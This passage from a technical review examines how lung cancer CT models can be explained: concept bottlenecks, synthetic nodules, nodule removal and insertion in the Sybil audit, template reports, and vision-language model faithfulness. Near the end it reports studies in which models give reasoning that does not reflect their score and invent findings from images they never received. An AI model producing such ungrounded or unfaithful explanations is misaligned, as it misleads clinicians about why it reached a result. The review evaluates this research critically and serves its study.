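The bottlenecks did better than classifiers given all the image features, but only the bottlenecks received the nodule's size, and size alone did just as well. Their advantage could therefore come from size, or from a few named inputs transferring better to a new hospital than thousands of unnamed ones. Giving the other classifiers the size too would be a fairer comparison, which Tushar and colleagues list as future work. They conclude that their bottleneck mainly adds transparency, which seems right, since eight descriptors gave no measurable improvement over diameter alone.

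Shape and texture may still be useful despite this result, because the size-matched test by Antonissen and colleagues found useful information in scans beyond the diameter. A bottleneck could miss that information because the software rates the descriptors badly, or because the information lies in features that LIDC-IDRI has no descriptors for, such as vessels and emphysema. Better ratings would fix the first problem, but the second requires a longer list of descriptors. Until developers have one, a bottleneck can use information about those missing features only through leakage.

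Bottleneck models are therefore useful mostly because radiologists can check and correct their ratings. A radiologist can compare "spiculation 4" with the scan in seconds and discount the score if the edge is smooth, which is impossible with 4,096 unnamed numbers. But if the model's ratings match radiologists' only as closely as Tushar and colleagues measured, many would need correcting. If radiologists have to re-rate most nodules, they could enter their ratings in an equation like PanCan and do without the network. A size-matched test of three versions of the same classifier, one using predicted descriptors, one using radiologists' descriptors and one using all image features, would show how much accuracy is lost at each step.

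## Altering nodules to test what drives a score

A researcher who suspects that a nodule raised a model's score can erase the nodule from the scan and run the model again. If nothing else in the scan changes, the edit must have caused any change in the score. A heat map can't establish this, because people have to infer from it how the score would change if the scan were different. Editing the scan tests the whole path from voxels to score, whereas correcting a descriptor in a bottleneck model changes only a number that the software has already extracted, so it tests only the steps after that.

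The edited scan has to resemble a real one, though. As in occlusion and deletion tests, a crude fill can change the score because it looks unlike anything in the training data, not because the nodule is missing. *Auditing Sybil* measured this problem by filling nodule regions in four simple ways, such as with the average or median density, and found that the calculated contribution of the same nodule varied with the fill.

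Researchers can avoid this problem by training a model on artificial images, so that an edited image is no more unusual than the others, or by using a generative network to fill the gap in a real scan with realistic tissue.

### Artificial nodules with a known rule

In *FunnyNodules*, Gallée, Xiong and colleagues (2026) wrote a program that draws grey ellipses resembling nodules. Roundness, spiculation, edge sharpness, size and brightness each run from 1 to 5, and internal structure is either present or absent. A formula turns these six attributes into a class from 1 to 5, which stands in for a diagnosis. Because the researchers wrote the formula, they know exactly how much each attribute should count, which nobody knows for real nodules. They can also redraw a nodule with one attribute changed and everything else the same, including the random noise.

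They trained five kinds of model on these images. ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 are standard networks that predicted the attributes and the class side by side. The others were Proto-Caps, a transformer with prototypes called HierViT, and a concept bottleneck. To measure how strongly a model responded to attribute a, they calculated

Δ(a) = average of [ f(x with a at its maximum) − f(x with a at its minimum) ]

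where f is the predicted class. For spiculation, the formula gives a difference of 1.4 and HierViT gave 1.63, so HierViT somewhat overstated the effect of spikes. The models handled most attributes about as well as this.

Roundness was the exception, because its effect depends on internal structure. The formula adds 2 for an oval shape and subtracts 2 for a round one if the nodule has no internal structure, and does the reverse if it has. The models reproduced this rule only for nodules without internal structure.

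A single average can hide such a rule. Changing a nodule from round to oval raises the underlying score by 4 if the nodule has no internal structure and lowers it by 4 if it does. If both kinds are equally common, Δ is 0, and a developer might conclude that roundness doesn't matter. Real nodule features can also depend on each other. In Lung-RADS, for example, texture determines which size thresholds apply.

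Gallée and colleagues also propose a Trust Index, which compares how well a model predicts the class with how well it predicts the attributes:

TI = P − Ā/P

P is the share of correct classes and Ā is the average share of correct attributes. On the five-point scales, an error of one point again counts as correct. A positive index is supposed to mean that the model gets the class right without having learned the attributes, and a negative one that it has learned the attributes but not how they determine the class. With 100 training images, the concept bottleneck had a P of only 0.48 and an index of −1.34, which implies that it got about 87% of the attributes right. It needed 1,800 images to reach a P of 0.95, while the other models already had a P between 0.74 and 0.85 with 100. The researchers had not tuned any of the models for this dataset, so the gap may be weak evidence about bottlenecks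 in general.

However, the index can't detect whether the class depends on the attributes. It is zero, the ideal result, whenever attribute accuracy (Ā) equals the square of class accuracy (P), as when a model gets 80% of classes and 64% of attributes right. ResNet-50 had a nearly ideal index of 0.001 with 1,800 training images, even though it is a side-by-side model. Redrawing the nodule with different spikes is a better test of whether the class depends on the attributes.

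The program also records which pixels show each attribute, such as the protruding points for spiculation and a ring around the border for edge sharpness. HierViT's attention maps for individual attributes mostly followed the general outline of the nodule and matched these regions poorly. Yet the training images HierViT selected to illustrate a nodule's spiculation had the right rating, to within one point, 99.8% of the time. A model can evidently rate spiculation well even when its attention map is of little use for locating it.

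Gallée and colleagues warn that their results don't carry over directly to real nodules, whose descriptors are less clear-cut and whose true rule is unknown. Testing a model that reads patients' scans requires editing those scans.

### Removing nodules from Sybil's scans

Sybil takes a single low-dose CT and estimates the risk of lung cancer over the following six years. A three-dimensional convolutional network turns the scan into features, which two branches then summarise. One branch keeps only the strongest responses, a step called max pooling. The other uses attention to give some regions more weight, and the developers trained it to favour areas that experts had marked. The last layer computes the risk up to year i as

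yᵢ = y₀ + O₁ + … + Oᵢ

where y₀ is a base risk and none of the yearly additions O is negative, so the predicted risk never falls over time.

Sybil's developers trained it on more than 28,000 NLST scans, and the model and its code are freely available. It also performed well on screening scans from hospitals in the United States and Taiwan, according to *Fairness Evaluation of Risk Estimation Models for Lung Cancer Screening* (2025). In *Auditing Sybil* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026), Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and colleagues tested what produces Sybil's scores. They analysed the log-odds of the base risk, which correlates at about 0.90 or higher with the risk for each year.

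To remove nodules, the researchers trained a diffusion model, a network that learns to restore damaged images in many small steps. They cut cubes of 64 × 64 × 64 voxels from NLST scans, blanked out random smooth shapes covering up to 40% of each cube, and trained the network to fill in the gaps. The training required no nodule labels. In the audit, the software blanks out a nodule and the network rebuilds the region from its surroundings, leaving everything outside the gap unchanged. Nodules rarely take up more than 0.1% of the lungs, so the network nearly always fills the gap with healthy tissue.

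Two radiologists checked the results on 40 small cubes of lung, 20 with real healthy tissue and 20 with a nodule replaced by generated tissue. They told the two kinds apart with an accuracy of 0.57, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing, and they tended to call the cubes real. But the test was small, and if both radiologists judged every cube, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.46 to 0.68, so they may have had some ability to spot the generated tissue.

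Sybil might also respond to traces in the generated tissue that radiologists can't see, such as a slight difference in noise. In a separate experiment, the researchers replaced random patches of lung, away from nodules and areas of high attention, and Sybil's score hardly changed. Generated lung tissue therefore doesn't seem to affect the score much by itself. Repeating the nodule removals five times, each with a different random start, also gave nearly the same contributions. They varied less than with the four simple fills, although repeating one method is an easier test than switching between four. Using several generators would be a fairer comparison.

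Removing a nodule completely depends on an accurate outline. Two radiologists had drawn precise outlines for iLDCT, an internal set of 243 scans. LUNA25 gives only the centre of each nodule, so the researchers used spheres as outlines. Spikes that stick out of a sphere would remain in the supposedly nodule-free scan, making the nodule's contribution look too small.

### Does Sybil add up its nodules?

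The audit calls its removal method SHNAP. For a scan with N nodules, the software creates every version of the scan with some nodules present and others removed, which makes 2ᴺ versions, and runs Sybil on each. It then uses Shapley values, extended to pairs of nodules, to describe the log-odds as

f ≈ μ + Σ φᵢnᵢ + Σ φᵢⱼnᵢnⱼ

Here μ is the log-odds with all nodules removed, nᵢ is 1 if nodule i is present and 0 if not, φᵢ is that nodule's own contribution, and φᵢⱼ is the extra effect of having nodules i and j together.

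Suppose a scan has log-odds of −4 without nodules, −2 with only nodule A, −3 with only nodule B, and −1.5 with both. A contributes 2 and B contributes 1. If their effects simply added up, the log-odds with both would be −1, so the pairwise term is −0.5. Sybil's design gives no reason to expect the effects to add up exactly. For example, max pooling keeps only the strongest response, so a second, similar nodule might add very little.

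The researchers conclude that Sybil works approximately like this formula. They measured the fit with R² over all versions of a scan. In most scans, the nodules' separate contributions gave a nearly perfect fit, and adding the pairwise terms eliminated almost all the remaining poor fits. The exceptions were mainly scans with very large nodules, which the diffusion model had trouble replacing.

For many scans, however, the formula will fit perfectly whatever scores Sybil gives, because it has as many adjustable numbers as the scan has versions. A scan with one nodule has two versions, and the formula has two adjustable numbers, μ and φ₁. A scan with two nodules has four versions and, with the pairwise term, four adjustable numbers. The last column of this table shows the average R² that an ordinary least-squares fit with pairwise terms would reach if the scores were random.

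| Nodules | Versions of the scan | Adjustable numbers without pairwise terms | Adjustable numbers with pairwise terms | Average R² for random scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 7 | 0.86 |
| 4 | 16 | 5 | 11 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 32 | 6 | 16 | 0.48 |

The evidence for the formula with pairwise terms therefore has to come from scans with at least three nodules, and even three make a weak test. The appendix plots the number of nodules per scan in histograms. LUNA25 has 6,163 nodules in 4,069 scans, an average of 1.51. If every scan has at least one nodule, that average means no more than 26% of scans can have three or more, and at least 48% have exactly one. The formula fits scans with one nodule perfectly even without pairwise terms. The audit used LUNA25's test split, where the shares may be somewhat different.

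The reported fits pool scans with different numbers of nodules, so the near-perfect results come largely from scans with too few nodules to produce any other result. Sybil may well add up nodules, but a convincing test would require reporting the fit separately for scans with four or more.

Most of the audit's other findings don't depend on this. When a scan has one nodule, the nodule's contribution is the score with it minus the score without it, so no formula is needed. But the researchers also take the good fit to mean that Sybil treats nodules as separate units, independent of their surroundings. That doesn't follow, because the method calculates new values of φ for every scan, so the fit could be perfect in one patient even if the same nodule counted for far more or far less in another.

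### Correct scores without the nodules

To express how much of a patient's risk came from nodules, the researchers calculated

(p − p₀) / p

where p is the risk for the original scan and p₀ is the risk after removing all nodules. If removing them lowers the risk from 20% to 8%, they account for 60% of it.

In LUNA25's benign cases, this share was mostly low, as it should be. The cancers fell into two groups, and in one the nodules contributed almost nothing. Sobieski and colleagues take this as a sign that Sybil's score often depends on the rest of the scan rather than on known cancers. The spherical outlines could explain part of the result if they missed parts of the tumours. In iLDCT, which has more severe cases and precise outlines, cancerous nodules contributed more, but so did some benign ones.

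For one patient with cancer in the audit, Sybil correctly gave a high risk score, but the nodules' total contribution to it was about zero. Each nodule on its own lowered the score compared with the nodule-free scan, and the pairwise effect cancelled this out. Printing "suspicious nodule" beside the score would have given a plausible explanation, but not a faithful one.

The high score may have had a sound basis, because the rest of a scan also contains information about risk, such as signs of emphysema. Age may also contribute, since the score after nodule removal tended to be higher in older patients (p = 0.05 in LUNA25 and 0.027 in iLDCT). The researchers suggest that Sybil infers age from features such as bone density, but they didn't test this by altering the bones in the scans.

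Some of Sybil's mistakes were easier to understand. In one false alarm, five nodules accounted for 60% of the risk, and nearly all of that came from a large, dense nodule in the upper right lung that would also worry a radiologist. In another, nodules accounted for 78%, mainly because of one with a dense centre and a ground-glass surround, which can be an invasive cancer or pneumonia. On that patient's later scans, though, most of the nodule contribution came from a different one.

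The case most relevant to spiculation is a missed cancer in a patient with two nodules near the pleura, the lung's outer lining, one of them spiculated. The spiculated nodule contributed more to the risk score than the other, as a radiologist would expect, but together they made up only 11% of an already low score.

### Electrodes and gown snaps

The researchers also replaced regions unrelated to nodules. They took the areas with the highest weights in Sybil's attention maps, filled them with generated content and calculated their contributions in the same way. The attention maps show which regions might affect the score, and replacing each region tests whether it does.

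In one benign case, two of these regions accounted for half of the predicted risk, and both were ECG electrodes stuck to the skin of the chest. In another scan, the region that contributed most contained what looked like metal snaps on a hospital gown, caught between the patient and the scanner table. The patient's chin, also in the scan, lowered the score. Further examples in the appendix include an enlarged thyroid gland and a metal object behind a patient's back.

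Removing these objects showed that Sybil's score depended on them, but the explanations for why are guesses. Sobieski and colleagues suppose that the electrodes were used to synchronise the scan with the heartbeat, and that Sybil had learned to associate them with serious illness. They could check the second idea by counting electrodes in the training scans of people with and without cancer. They also suggest that Sybil responded to the chin as it would to a large benign nodule, which is harder to check.

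The size of the electrode effect is also in some doubt. The experiment with random patches showed that generated tissue inside the lungs barely affects Sybil, but it didn't test generated skin or air outside them. Replacing patches of bare skin next to the electrodes would settle this. A few striking cases also don't show how often such objects matter. Still, a hospital could hardly accept a risk score that falls by half when someone takes off the electrodes, and neither a high AUROC nor a map of the lungs would have revealed the problem.

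### The same nodule in different places

Removal can test a nodule only where it happens to be. To find out how location affects the score, the researchers took nodules from some patients and inserted them into others, a method they call SNAP. The contribution of nodule r at location c is

ψ = f(scan with r at c) − f(original scan)

which is again a difference in log-odds.

Pasting in a nodule leaves a visible seam, so the software adds noise to the region and then uses the diffusion model to remove that noise. Too little noise leaves the seam in place, while too much means the model redraws the nodule and changes its features. Two radiologists compared 110 pairs of original and inserted nodules at 11 noise levels and judged whether the structure, the signs of malignancy and the fit with the background had changed. A level of 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, worked best, and the researchers used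 it throughout. If the researchers divided the pairs evenly among the levels, only ten were at 0.3. Even if the radiologists had approved all ten, the 95% confidence interval for the true approval rate would extend down to 69%.

The main experiment placed 20 nodules, half of them malignant, in 12 patients' scans. Each nodule was placed at about 900 locations in each patient's scan, for around 200,000 insertions in total. On average, a nodule raised the score more in the upper lobes than in the middle or lower ones, and whether it was in the left or right lung made no difference. This matches the PanCan equation. Nobody gave Sybil such a rule, so it must have learned the pattern from the scans. The effect was similar in all 12 patients.

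According to the audit, malignant nodules raised the score less when they were near the pleura, while benign ones contributed about the same everywhere. This fits the missed cancer described above and another in which Sybil gave almost no weight to a malignant nodule at the pleura in several yearly scans. The pattern is worrying because adenocarcinoma, the most common lung cancer, usually starts in the outer part of the lung.

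The size of this effect is less clear. Distance from the pleura explained only 7% of the variation in the contributions. The trend was highly significant (p < 0.001), but the thousands of insertions used the same 20 nodules and 12 patients, so they are not independent observations, and a test that treats them as independent would give too small a p-value. When the researchers let the effect of distance differ between nodules, the share explained rose to 46%. If that version also gave each nodule its own average contribution, much of the increase could mean that some nodules raise the score more than others wherever they are.

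It is also unknown why Sybil responds less near the pleura. Sobieski and colleagues suspect zero-padding, the zeros that convolutional networks add around an image so that their filters can work at its edges. Padding can weaken a network's responses there. The chest wall and usually some air separate the lung from the edge of the image, but the effect of padding could still reach the lung through many layers of filters. Running Sybil on scans with a wider margin, or with the patient shifted to one side, would test this explanation without any generated tissue.

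In a single patient, a map of more than 5,000 insertions of one malignant nodule showed a strong response at the base of the lung, a weaker one near the pleura and none at a third location, where the surrounding tissue may have masked the nodule, though this is also a guess. The nodule had the same spikes and texture at all three locations but contributed very different amounts. A statement such as "spiculation adds 0.8" can't be true of Sybil in general if the whole nodule's contribution depends so much on its location.

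### Changing one descriptor at a time

Every nodule edit in the audit removed or inserted a whole nodule. Erasing a spiculated nodule removes its size, density, spikes and position together, so the change in the score is their combined effect. In the missed cancer, the spiculated nodule may have contributed more than its neighbour because of its spikes, or because it was larger or denser. The audit therefore didn't measure how much weight Sybil gives to spiculation.

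Measuring that would require two versions of one nodule in the same scan, one spiculated and one smooth, with the same size and texture. No published study appears to have run a malignancy model on CT scans edited in this way. In their bottleneck experiment, Tushar and colleagues raised the predicted spiculation while keeping size fixed, but they changed the classifier's input rather than the scan. Smoothing the nodule in the scan could change several predicted descriptors together, or barely affect the one labelled "spiculation".

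Generators that could produce such pairs are starting to appear. *Controllable Lung Nodule Synthesis via Histogram-Regularized Latent Diffusion Models* (2026) describes one that draws a nodule into a healthy CT scan, with separate controls for the nodule's type (solid, part-solid or ground-glass), range of densities, and outline. A researcher could keep the type and density range the same and replace a smooth outline with a spiky one. But the generator works on a compressed version of the scan, so someone would have to check that thin spikes survive. *Auditing Sybil* also lists a 2025 model by Kim and colleagues that alters a nodule's shape and texture to match chosen measurements, and an earlier one, M3DSYNTH, that shrinks or enlarges existing nodules.

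Other generators take descriptors as inputs but are less suited to testing CT models. *Minimum Data, Maximum Impact* (2025) uses the LIDC-IDRI ratings, including spiculation and margin, to make extra training images, but every nodule fills its 32 × 32 pixel crop, so its actual size is lost. *A Diffusion-Driven Fine-Grained Nodule Synthesis Framework for Enhanced Lung Nodule Detection* (2026) can make a border regular or irregular, but on ordinary chest X-rays. The anatomy around the nodule also needs care. In *LAND*, Oliveras, Marí and colleagues (2025) found that a CT generator produced incorrect anatomy when they gave it the outline of the nodule but not of the lungs.

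Controlled experiments already exist for size and location. In *iTrialSpace*, Tushar, Momy and colleagues (2026) combined the outlines of real nodules with the anatomy of other patients and used a generator to produce a complete CT scan from each combination. They tested three general medical models that work with both images and text. One task was to sort nodules into four size classes, where guessing would be right 25% of the time. With the usual mix of sizes in screening, BiomedCLIP was right in 41.3% of cases and MedGemma in 51.5%. When all size groups were equally common, their accuracy dropped to 20.3% and 20.8%. Both models had apparently relied on which sizes are common rather than the size of the nodule in the image.

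The source of the surrounding anatomy also affected accuracy more than the source of the nodule. BiomedCLIP's accuracy on size varied by 29.3 percentage points depending on which dataset the anatomy came from, compared with 3.3 points for the nodule's dataset. For MedGemma, the figures were 13.4 and 4.0. These are not cancer models, and the study didn't test malignancy or texture, so the results don't directly show how a nodule scorer would behave. But they suggest that an experiment on spiculation should use scans from many patients and several hospitals. Generated scans seem acceptable for comparing models, since accuracy on them closely tracked accuracy on real scans across 36 combinations of model, task and image marking (rank correlation 0.93).

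An experiment on spiculation would also have to define what it means to keep a nodule's size the same. Suppose a smooth nodule is 13 mm wide and the researcher adds spikes 2 mm long on opposite sides. Its longest diameter is now 17 mm, and in the PanCan equation the extra 4 mm adds 0.59 to the log-odds, not much less than the 0.77 for spiculation. If the researcher keeps the longest diameter at 13 mm instead, the body of the nodule shrinks to 9 mm and loses two-thirds of its volume. Keeping the total volume the same is probably the best compromise, but a model that responds to diameter would still score the two versions differently. Reporting the result under more than one definition would show how much of the apparent effect of spikes comes from size.

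Redrawing a nodule with the generator itself affects the score, and the researcher can measure this effect by redrawing the nodule with its original outline. If that alone raises the log-odds by 0.3 and redrawing it with spikes raises them by 0.8, the spikes account for about 0.5. In real scans, spikes tend to occur with larger size and other signs of cancer, so a generator trained on such scans may add some of those signs along with the spikes. To check for this, radiologists who don't know which version is which should also rate the other descriptors.

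## How a written reason gets into the report

A risk score of 62% and the sentence "suspicious because of a spiculated margin" may come from one calculation or from two programs that share only the scan. Software can fill in a template with descriptor ratings or attributions. A vision-language model, which takes in images and text and writes text, can describe the nodule while a different model scores it. Or one language model can write both the score and the reasons for it. All of these methods can produce the same sentence, so a radiologist can't tell from the wording whether the stated reason is connected to the score.

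### Filling in a template

A template is a sentence with gaps that a program fills by looking up a fixed phrase for each number, so the same numbers always produce the same sentence. *ConfTriage* (Islam, Abdaljalil and colleagues, 2026) includes a template for the eight LIDC-IDRI descriptors. It starts with the nodule's diameter and location, then adds a phrase for each rating. For example, a margin rating of 1 becomes "poorly defined" and a 5 becomes "sharp".

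This sentence describes the nodule and has no connection to a malignancy score. It is only as accurate as the ratings it is based on. The ratings that Tushar and colleagues predicted from CT features vary about 40% as much as radiologists' ratings, so a template that rounded them to whole points would give most nodules the same phrase for spiculation and would rarely print "marked".

If the template takes attributions instead, the sentence gives a number that is part of the score. For the woman's 13 mm nodule, software could take 0.77 from the PanCan equation and print "spiculation added 0.77 to the log-odds, compared with the same nodule without spikes". A concept bottleneck allows the same kind of sentence. The developer still has to choose which contributions to print. A template limited to shape and texture would correctly report that spiculation and part-solid texture raised the woman's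 score, but it would omit size, by far the largest contribution.

### A sentence as the only input

Islam and colleagues used five general-purpose language models to predict whether a nodule was malignant from their template's sentence alone, without the scan. The sentence therefore worked like a concept bottleneck made of words. On 955 LIDC-IDRI nodules, the AUROC ranged from 0.796 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.907 for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. The "malignant" label was again based on radiologists' suspicion rather than a diagnosis.

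Even in this design, a descriptor can appear in the sentence without mattering much. When Islam and colleagues deleted spiculation from the descriptions, the AUROC went from 0.907 to 0.912. Deleting only the margin gave 0.900, and deleting both gave 0.902. The comparison is a little uncertain because the confidence interval for the full sentence is twice as wide as the others, which suggests a smaller set of nodules. AUROC also measures only ranking, so the scores of individual spiculated nodules may have changed. But "spiculated" evidently added little beyond the rest of the sentence.

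In another test, Islam and colleagues replaced the descriptors with their opposites, so that "smooth" became "spiculated". Gemini's AUROC fell from 0.909 to 0.820 and GPT-4o-mini's from 0.790 to 0.615. They take such drops as evidence that the models use the meaning of the descriptions. That is probably right, but the drops are surprisingly small. If Gemini had relied only on the descriptors, reversing all of them should have nearly reversed its ranking, giving an AUROC of around 0.09. Its ranking must have depended mostly on something the reversal left unchanged, most likely the diameter, which the template gives in millimetres and which none of the tests removed.

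The form of the input mattered more than the word "spiculated". Mistral-Large had an AUROC of 0.901 when the ratings were written as a sentence and 0.564 when the same ratings were given as bare numbers, perhaps because "margin: 5" doesn't show whether a high rating means a sharp margin.

### Answering questions about a nodule

A vision-language model can describe a nodule directly from the image, without the ratings a template needs. *Visual question answering-based image-finding generation for pulmonary nodules on chest CT* (Nagao, Urata and colleagues, 2026) describes one, built at Meijo University in Japan, that answers questions about a nodule. The researchers took the median LIDC-IDRI ratings for six descriptors and converted each rating into a fixed phrase. They then trained BLIP, an existing vision-language model, to produce these phrases from a single CT slice and a question such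 as "Does this nodule exhibit spiculation?", so the model in effect had to learn the output of a template. Each image was a square twice as wide as the nodule's long axis, so every nodule filled about the same share of its image and the image didn't show its size.

The main check compared the wording of the generated answers with the reference phrases for 208 test images. The CIDEr score, which measures how many word sequences two texts share and gives more weight to rare ones, was 3.896. An earlier BLIP model trained on data from one hospital scored 0.903, but the two scores aren't directly comparable because the reference texts were different, and stock phrases are easier to match than free prose. Word overlap is also a poor guide to accuracy here, since one wrong word can change the description of a nodule from smooth to spiculated.

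Nagao and colleagues therefore also converted the answers back into ratings. On scales from 1 to 5, the average error was 0.67 points for sphericity, 0.72 for margin and 0.42 for texture. They also express these errors as "consistency" values of 0.82 to 0.90, but a program that was wrong by a full point on every nodule would still score 0.75. The model answers questions about spiculation and lobulation too, but they give no such figures for either. No radiologist checked the model's answers.

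HospiMedica's *Interactive AI Tool Supports Explainable Lung Nodule Assessment* (2026) reports that the researchers think the question-and-answer format can make the reasoning process more transparent. But the system doesn't produce a malignancy score, so its answers can't reveal the reasoning behind one. A hospital could display the answers next to another model's score, but they would still only describe the nodule.

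*FZ-VLM* (Dutta, Manokaran and colleagues, 2026) uses two models. The first, Florence-2, takes one slice of the scan and outputs the nodule's location, diameter, margin and attenuation (its density type, such as ground-glass). The second, Zephyr-7B, receives only those four values, not the image, and writes a description or a follow-up recommendation from them. A radiologist who doubts a sentence can therefore trace it back to a value and compare that value with the scan.

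Many of the values are wrong, though. On held-out NLST images, Florence-2 was right about the location in 77% of cases, the attenuation in 79% and the margin in 68%. If these errors were independent, all three would be right for only 42% of nodules. The diameter was off by 2.6 mm on average, enough to move a nodule across a Lung-RADS threshold. Radiologists nevertheless rated Zephyr's texts as 93.9% accurate. The two results are hard to reconcile unless the radiologists mostly judged whether the text matched the values Zephyr was given.

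*LungNoduleAgent* (2025) uses a more direct check. For each nodule, it turns the dataset's annotations into yes-or-no questions and tests the generated description against them. Some questions cover features the nodule has, and others check for irrelevant or invented details. The second kind is essential for spiculation, because a model could pass the first kind by calling every nodule spiculated.

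### Matching scans with sentences

CLIP, a type of vision-language model, doesn't write text. It has one encoder for images and one for text, and training pulls the features of each image towards those of its own caption and away from the others. Zhuang, Tabatabaei and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language Model-Based Semantic-Guided Imaging Biomarker for Early Lung Cancer Detection*, adapted it to nodules. For 1,246 NLST nodules, they had radiologists' ratings of 19 features, and they added 2,625 lesions from LIDC-IDRI. Another language model, Gemini, turned the ratings into sentences like those in a radiology report. For a batch of B nodules, one part of the training loss is

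L = −(1/B) Σᵢ log [ exp(s(Iᵢ, Tᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(s(Iᵢ, Tⱼ)/τ) ]

where s is the similarity between image i and text j, and τ is a number that training adjusts. The loss is small when each nodule resembles its own sentence much more than the other nodules' sentences.

To describe a new nodule, the software compares its image with a set of candidate sentences, such as one for a smooth margin and one for a spiculated margin, and converts the similarities into probabilities. Zhuang and colleagues call this zero-shot prediction because they trained no separate classifier for any descriptor. However, the training sentences contained the descriptors, so the model still learned from radiologists' ratings, though less directly.

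| Feature | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Attachment to the pleura | 0.84 |
| Margin | 0.81 |
| Consistency (solid, part-solid and so on) | 0.81 |
| Shape | 0.67 |
| Reticulation (a net-like pattern) | 0.41 |

The margin figure is an average over smooth, lobulated, spiculated and ill-defined margins, so it doesn't show how well the model recognises spikes in particular. The AUROC of 0.41 for reticulation is below chance, but only 12% of nodules lacked reticulation, probably about 30 in the test set. With so few, random predictions could easily produce that result.

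In predicting cancer diagnosed within a year, the model had an AUROC of 0.895 on 188 NLST patients and 0.888 on 1,120 patients from the Duke screening dataset, where Sybil reached 0.869. On two small sets of non-screening patients, its AUROC was 0.76 and 0.77, compared with 0.66 and 0.73 for Sybil.

A separate branch computes this malignancy score from the image features, without using the similarities to the candidate sentences, so this is another side-by-side model. Training on the sentences raised the score's average AUROC on the NLST patients from 0.811 to 0.885. A logistic regression on the radiologists' ratings reached 0.888, so good descriptors seem to contain about as much information on cancer as the network extracts. That makes it plausible that the network relies on similar features, but Zhuang and colleagues didn't test this.

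Information about the diagnosis may also leak into the descriptors. Both encoders were trained to help predict the diagnosis, and Zhuang and colleagues suspect that signs of malignancy dominate the match between images and text. "Spiculated" could then partly mean "looks like cancer". To help settle this, researchers could take nodules that radiologists had all rated as smooth and compare the spiculation output for the cancerous and benign ones.

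### One model for the score and the reason

A language model writes its output one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token can depend on the image, the prompt and everything the model has written so far. The written reasons can therefore influence the score only if they come before it, in what is called a chain of thought. Even then, the model may get the score directly from the image.

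The explanation "the margin is spiculated, so the risk is high" is faithful only if the word "spiculated" comes from the scan and the score depends on the spikes. Experiments with medical vision-language models have tested parts of this process, mostly on other kinds of image.

Bhowal and Mahanta (2026), in *Position, Not Provenance*, tested whether models' answers follow their stated reasoning. They gave two open models, LLaVA-Med and MedGemma, 1,000 questions each about head scans, chest X-rays and abdominal CT. After a model had written its reasoning, another language model changed exactly one clinical detail in it, such as "left" to "right", and identified the answer the edited text implied. The researchers then either presented the edited text in the prompt as evidence or inserted it as if the model had just written it, leaving only the answer to write. The table shows how often the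 answer changed to the one the edited text implied.

| Detail changed | LLaVA-Med, as evidence | LLaVA-Med, as own text | MedGemma, as evidence | MedGemma, as own text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 33% | 74% | 56% | 62% |
| Presence or absence | 42% | 86% | 72% | 74% |
| Size | 18% | 73% | 45% | 64% |
| Density | 24% | 47% | 37% | 38% |
| Left or right | 3% | 17% | 26% | 47% |

Rewording the reasoning without changing the facts altered at most 3.3% of answers, so the effect comes from the content. Bhowal and Mahanta conclude that both models use their stated reasoning for most questions, and think the second method is the better test.

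But some of this may only show that a model avoids contradicting itself. LLaVA-Med's reasoning averaged 11 words and often just stated the answer. If the question is whether the heart is enlarged and the reasoning is that it appears enlarged, editing the reasoning rewrites the answer. The word "spiculated" doesn't determine a malignancy score in the same way. Edits to density, which is closer to nodule texture, had less effect, although the LLaVA-Med figure comes from only 17 questions. LLaVA-Med also got just 57% of the yes-or-no questions right to begin with, so it had little information from the image to set against the edited text.

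Planted opinions can affect answers too. Bhowal and Mahanta labelled the same edited text as a note from either a senior radiologist or a medical student. MedGemma changed its answer in 46.1% of cases with the radiologist label and 42.5% with the student label, a small but statistically significant difference. LLaVA-Med responded about equally to both. Bhowal and Mahanta also describe an earlier experiment by Moll and colleagues, who planted a fake radiologist's opinion, a leaked answer or a box drawn on a chest X-ray and checked whether the model's reasoning mentioned it. Hints in the text shifted the explanations more than hints in the image.

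### Reasons for images that aren't there

Editing the reasoning can't show whether it came from the image. The simplest test is to remove the image. Felizzi, Riccomi and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Vision Language Models Truly Grounded in Medical Images?*, gave four commercial models 60 questions from an Italian medical exam, first with the real image and then with a blank one. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 83% to 55%, largely because it refused to answer without an image. The other three lost only 2 to 9 percentage points and still got 77% to 81% right.

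All four models sometimes justified their answers with findings from images they didn't have. One question used a chest X-ray with ECG electrodes on it. Without the X-ray, GPT-5-mini chose the right answer and justified it by describing how regularly the objects were spaced. Models can often work out the answer to an exam question from its long case history. A screening scan usually comes with much less text, but the prompt might still mention a 13 mm nodule in a heavy smoker. Medical writing associates such nodules with spikes, so a model could write "spiculated" without using the scan.

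The behaviour persists in models newer than these four. *Mirage* (Asadi, 2026) reports that frontier models readily produced detailed findings and reasoning for medical images that nobody had supplied, and did markedly worse when told openly that they had to guess. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) found that ten base models answered as if they had valid evidence at rates from 45% to 88% when the image was blank or unrelated. Extra training lowered the rates to between 3% and 18%, but also made the models refuse some valid images. In the remaining failures, the image was of the right kind but was the wrong one. In screening, that would be another patient's scan or a crop of another nodule, which is a likelier mix-up than a blank file.

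A model can also give a correct answer for a wrong reason when it has the image. *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney* (2025) asked ten models whether images showed typical or atypical anatomy. GPT-5 recognised 93 of the 100 atypical images, and most of the others did about as well. But most models didn't name the abnormality as their reason. Most also called the majority of the typical images atypical, so many of the correct answers probably came from a tendency to answer "atypical".

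### Changing the image and reading the reason

Removing one finding is more informative than removing the whole image. *CheXthought* (2026) describes a test for chest X-rays that blacks out the region showing a disease and counts how often a model still reports the disease. The same test on nodules would expose a model that writes "spiculated" regardless of the scan, although it would hide the whole nodule and not just its spikes.

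*Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) adapts two tests from research on text for use on everyday photographs. One removes an object from the photograph and, if the model's answer changes, checks whether the explanation had mentioned that object. The other also measures how far the predicted probabilities move, and calculates whether explanations mention an object more often when removing it shifts those probabilities more.

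The idea carries over to CT, but the second version suits malignancy scores much better. A test that counted only changed decisions would miss the 19 percentage points that spiculation adds to the woman's PanCan risk, because her nodule is above the 10% threshold either way. But the correlation can't be calculated for a model that mentions spiculation for every spiculated nodule, because the mentions don't vary. Results from photographs don't transfer directly to CT, because spiculation is a matter of degree, whereas an object such as a dog is either in the picture or not.

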